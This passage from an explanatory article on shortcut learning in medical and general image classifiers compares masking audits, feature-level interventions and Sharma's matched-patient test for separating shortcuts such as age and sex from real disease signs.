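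They also found that sex could be predicted almost as well from the balanced X-ray network's internal features as from the biased network's, with AUCs of 0.91 and 0.92 for a ResNet50. Yet the balanced network did much better on its worst-performing group. A network can therefore encode a patient's sex without relying on it for the diagnosis.

OSCAR measures agreement between importance maps but does not test what happens when a region is hidden. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up audit, tests this, again with deliberately skewed training sets. It divides each image into 256 cells and hides the 32 most associated with the shortcut, the 32 most associated with the task, or 32 random cells.

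The shortcut is the patient's sex in CheXpert (chest X-rays), the medical centre in Camelyon17 (tissue samples), and the source collection in ISIC2019 (skin lesions). The table shows how hiding the cells changed the accuracy gap between the best and worst groups, in percentage points. A negative number means the gap shrank. The masks come from maps averaged over similar images.

| Dataset and network | Original gap | Shortcut cells hidden | Task cells hidden | Random cells hidden |
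|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, ResNet50 | 41.4 | −5.9 | +5.4 | −5.7 |
| CheXpert, ViT | 36.9 | −7.3 | +21.4 | +23.2 |
| Camelyon17, ResNet50 | 39.8 | +9.7 | +14.6 | +1.9 |
| Camelyon17, ViT | 31.6 | +7.9 | +11.8 | +4.3 |
| ISIC2019, ResNet50 | 25.0 | +2.2 | +6.7 | +15.2 |
| ISIC2019, ViT | 38.2 | −3.7 | −4.0 | −1.5 |

Hiding the shortcut cells helped on CheXpert but widened the gap on Camelyon17. The audit suggests that shortcut and task evidence are harder to separate by location in Camelyon17's tissue images than in CheXpert's X-rays. This is plausible because differences in staining and scanners affect the whole image, including any tumour, so no mask can remove these cues without also hiding the tumour.

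The comparison with random masking makes even the good results less certain. For the ResNet50 on CheXpert, hiding random cells reduced the gap almost as much as hiding the shortcut cells. With a separate map for each image, hiding the shortcut cells reduced the ResNet50's gap clearly more than random masking did, but it widened the gap for the ViT. The researchers call the masking tests inconclusive because hiding cells also makes the images unusual.

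They had more success changing features inside the networks. Weakening features in shortcut cells and strengthening those in task cells reduced the gap on Camelyon17 by about 3 points for both networks. Weakening the features in shortcut cells alone did not reliably help there, so the improvement cannot all come from removing the shortcut.

### Shortcut or real biology

Sometimes the shortcut and the disease affect the same part of the body. Ageing and glaucoma both change the optic disc, and glaucoma is more common in older people. If a classifier gets worse without information about age, it may have been treating older eyes as diseased. Or the signs of glaucoma may resemble the signs of age, so that removing information about age also removes some of the signs of glaucoma. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, calls the second case an overlap and proposes a way to distinguish the two.

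The method works on internal features rather than pixels. A large pretrained network turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, and a simple classifier learns to predict the disease from them. Sharma removes the directions in these features that correspond to age and sex, retrains the classifier, and measures the change in AUC. Predictions got worse in all 12 combinations of network, dataset and disease.

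He then repeats the test on matched patients, pairing each diseased patient with a healthy one of similar age and, where possible, the same sex. Age and sex no longer predict the disease in this group, so removing a shortcut should cost nothing, whereas removing an overlap should still hurt. Since removing any two directions can cost some accuracy, Sharma subtracts the average effect of removing directions computed from randomly reassigned ages and sexes:

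$$E = \Delta_{\text{matched}} - \text{average } \Delta_{\text{shuffled}}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change in AUC. An $E$ near zero suggests a shortcut, and a clearly negative $E$ suggests an overlap.

In PAPILA, a set of eye photographs in which the healthy subjects are younger than the glaucoma patients, removing age and sex lowered AUC by 0.03 to 0.09. The loss disappeared after Sharma matched 79 pairs by age. The classifiers still reached an AUC of 0.72 to 0.80 on the matched eyes, so they had been using real signs of glaucoma as well as age. In four other combinations, matching by age left a small loss that looked like an overlap, but it disappeared when he also matched by sex.

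Sharma concludes that shortcuts best explain all 12 results. The evidence against an overlap is weaker than this conclusion suggests, particularly for eyes. When he planted a strong overlap in the features of one eye dataset, removing age and sex lowered AUC by 0.125 on all patients, but $E$ was only −0.007. The test cannot reliably detect effects smaller than 0.005, so it could miss a moderate overlap. The test was more sensitive on chest X-rays, where a planted overlap of the same strength gave −0.024.

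A deletion mask could not have shown whether the classifier responds to ageing or to glaucoma, because the mask may cover the same optic disc in either case.

### Tests that can settle the question

These studies use five kinds of test to check whether a suspected cue is a shortcut. The leash is a convenient example because nobody has tested it.

| Test | How to apply it to the leash | What a positive result would show |
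|---|---|---|
| Remove the region | edit the leash out of the photograph | the label depended on the leash in that photograph |
| Show it alone | photograph a leash on a hook | the leash can trigger "dog" without a dog |
| Transplant it | paste the leash into a picture of a cat | the leash can override evidence for another animal |
| Compare matched groups | compare dogs of the same breed in similar places, with and without a leash | the difference is not due to breed or place |
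| Change the setting | test photographs from a place where few dogs wear leashes | the classifier makes more mistakes when the correlation weakens |

A deletion mask tests only the effect of removing a region from one photograph and replacing it with one filler. But the search for a mask can find a region nobody suspected, which the other tests can then examine. A sufficient region comes closer to showing the cue alone, but its background is artificial, so real photographs of the cue, like those in Spurious ImageNet, are more convincing.

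Removing a cue and transplanting it together give good evidence that a classifier relies on it when the cue has a clear location. Matched groups are more useful when the cue is spread out or shares its location with the object. Calling the cue a shortcut also requires showing that it stops predicting the label under some realistic change. The test has to compare images where the suspected cue still matches the label with images where it does not. A general fall in accuracy at a new hospital is not enough, because hospitals differ in many ways.
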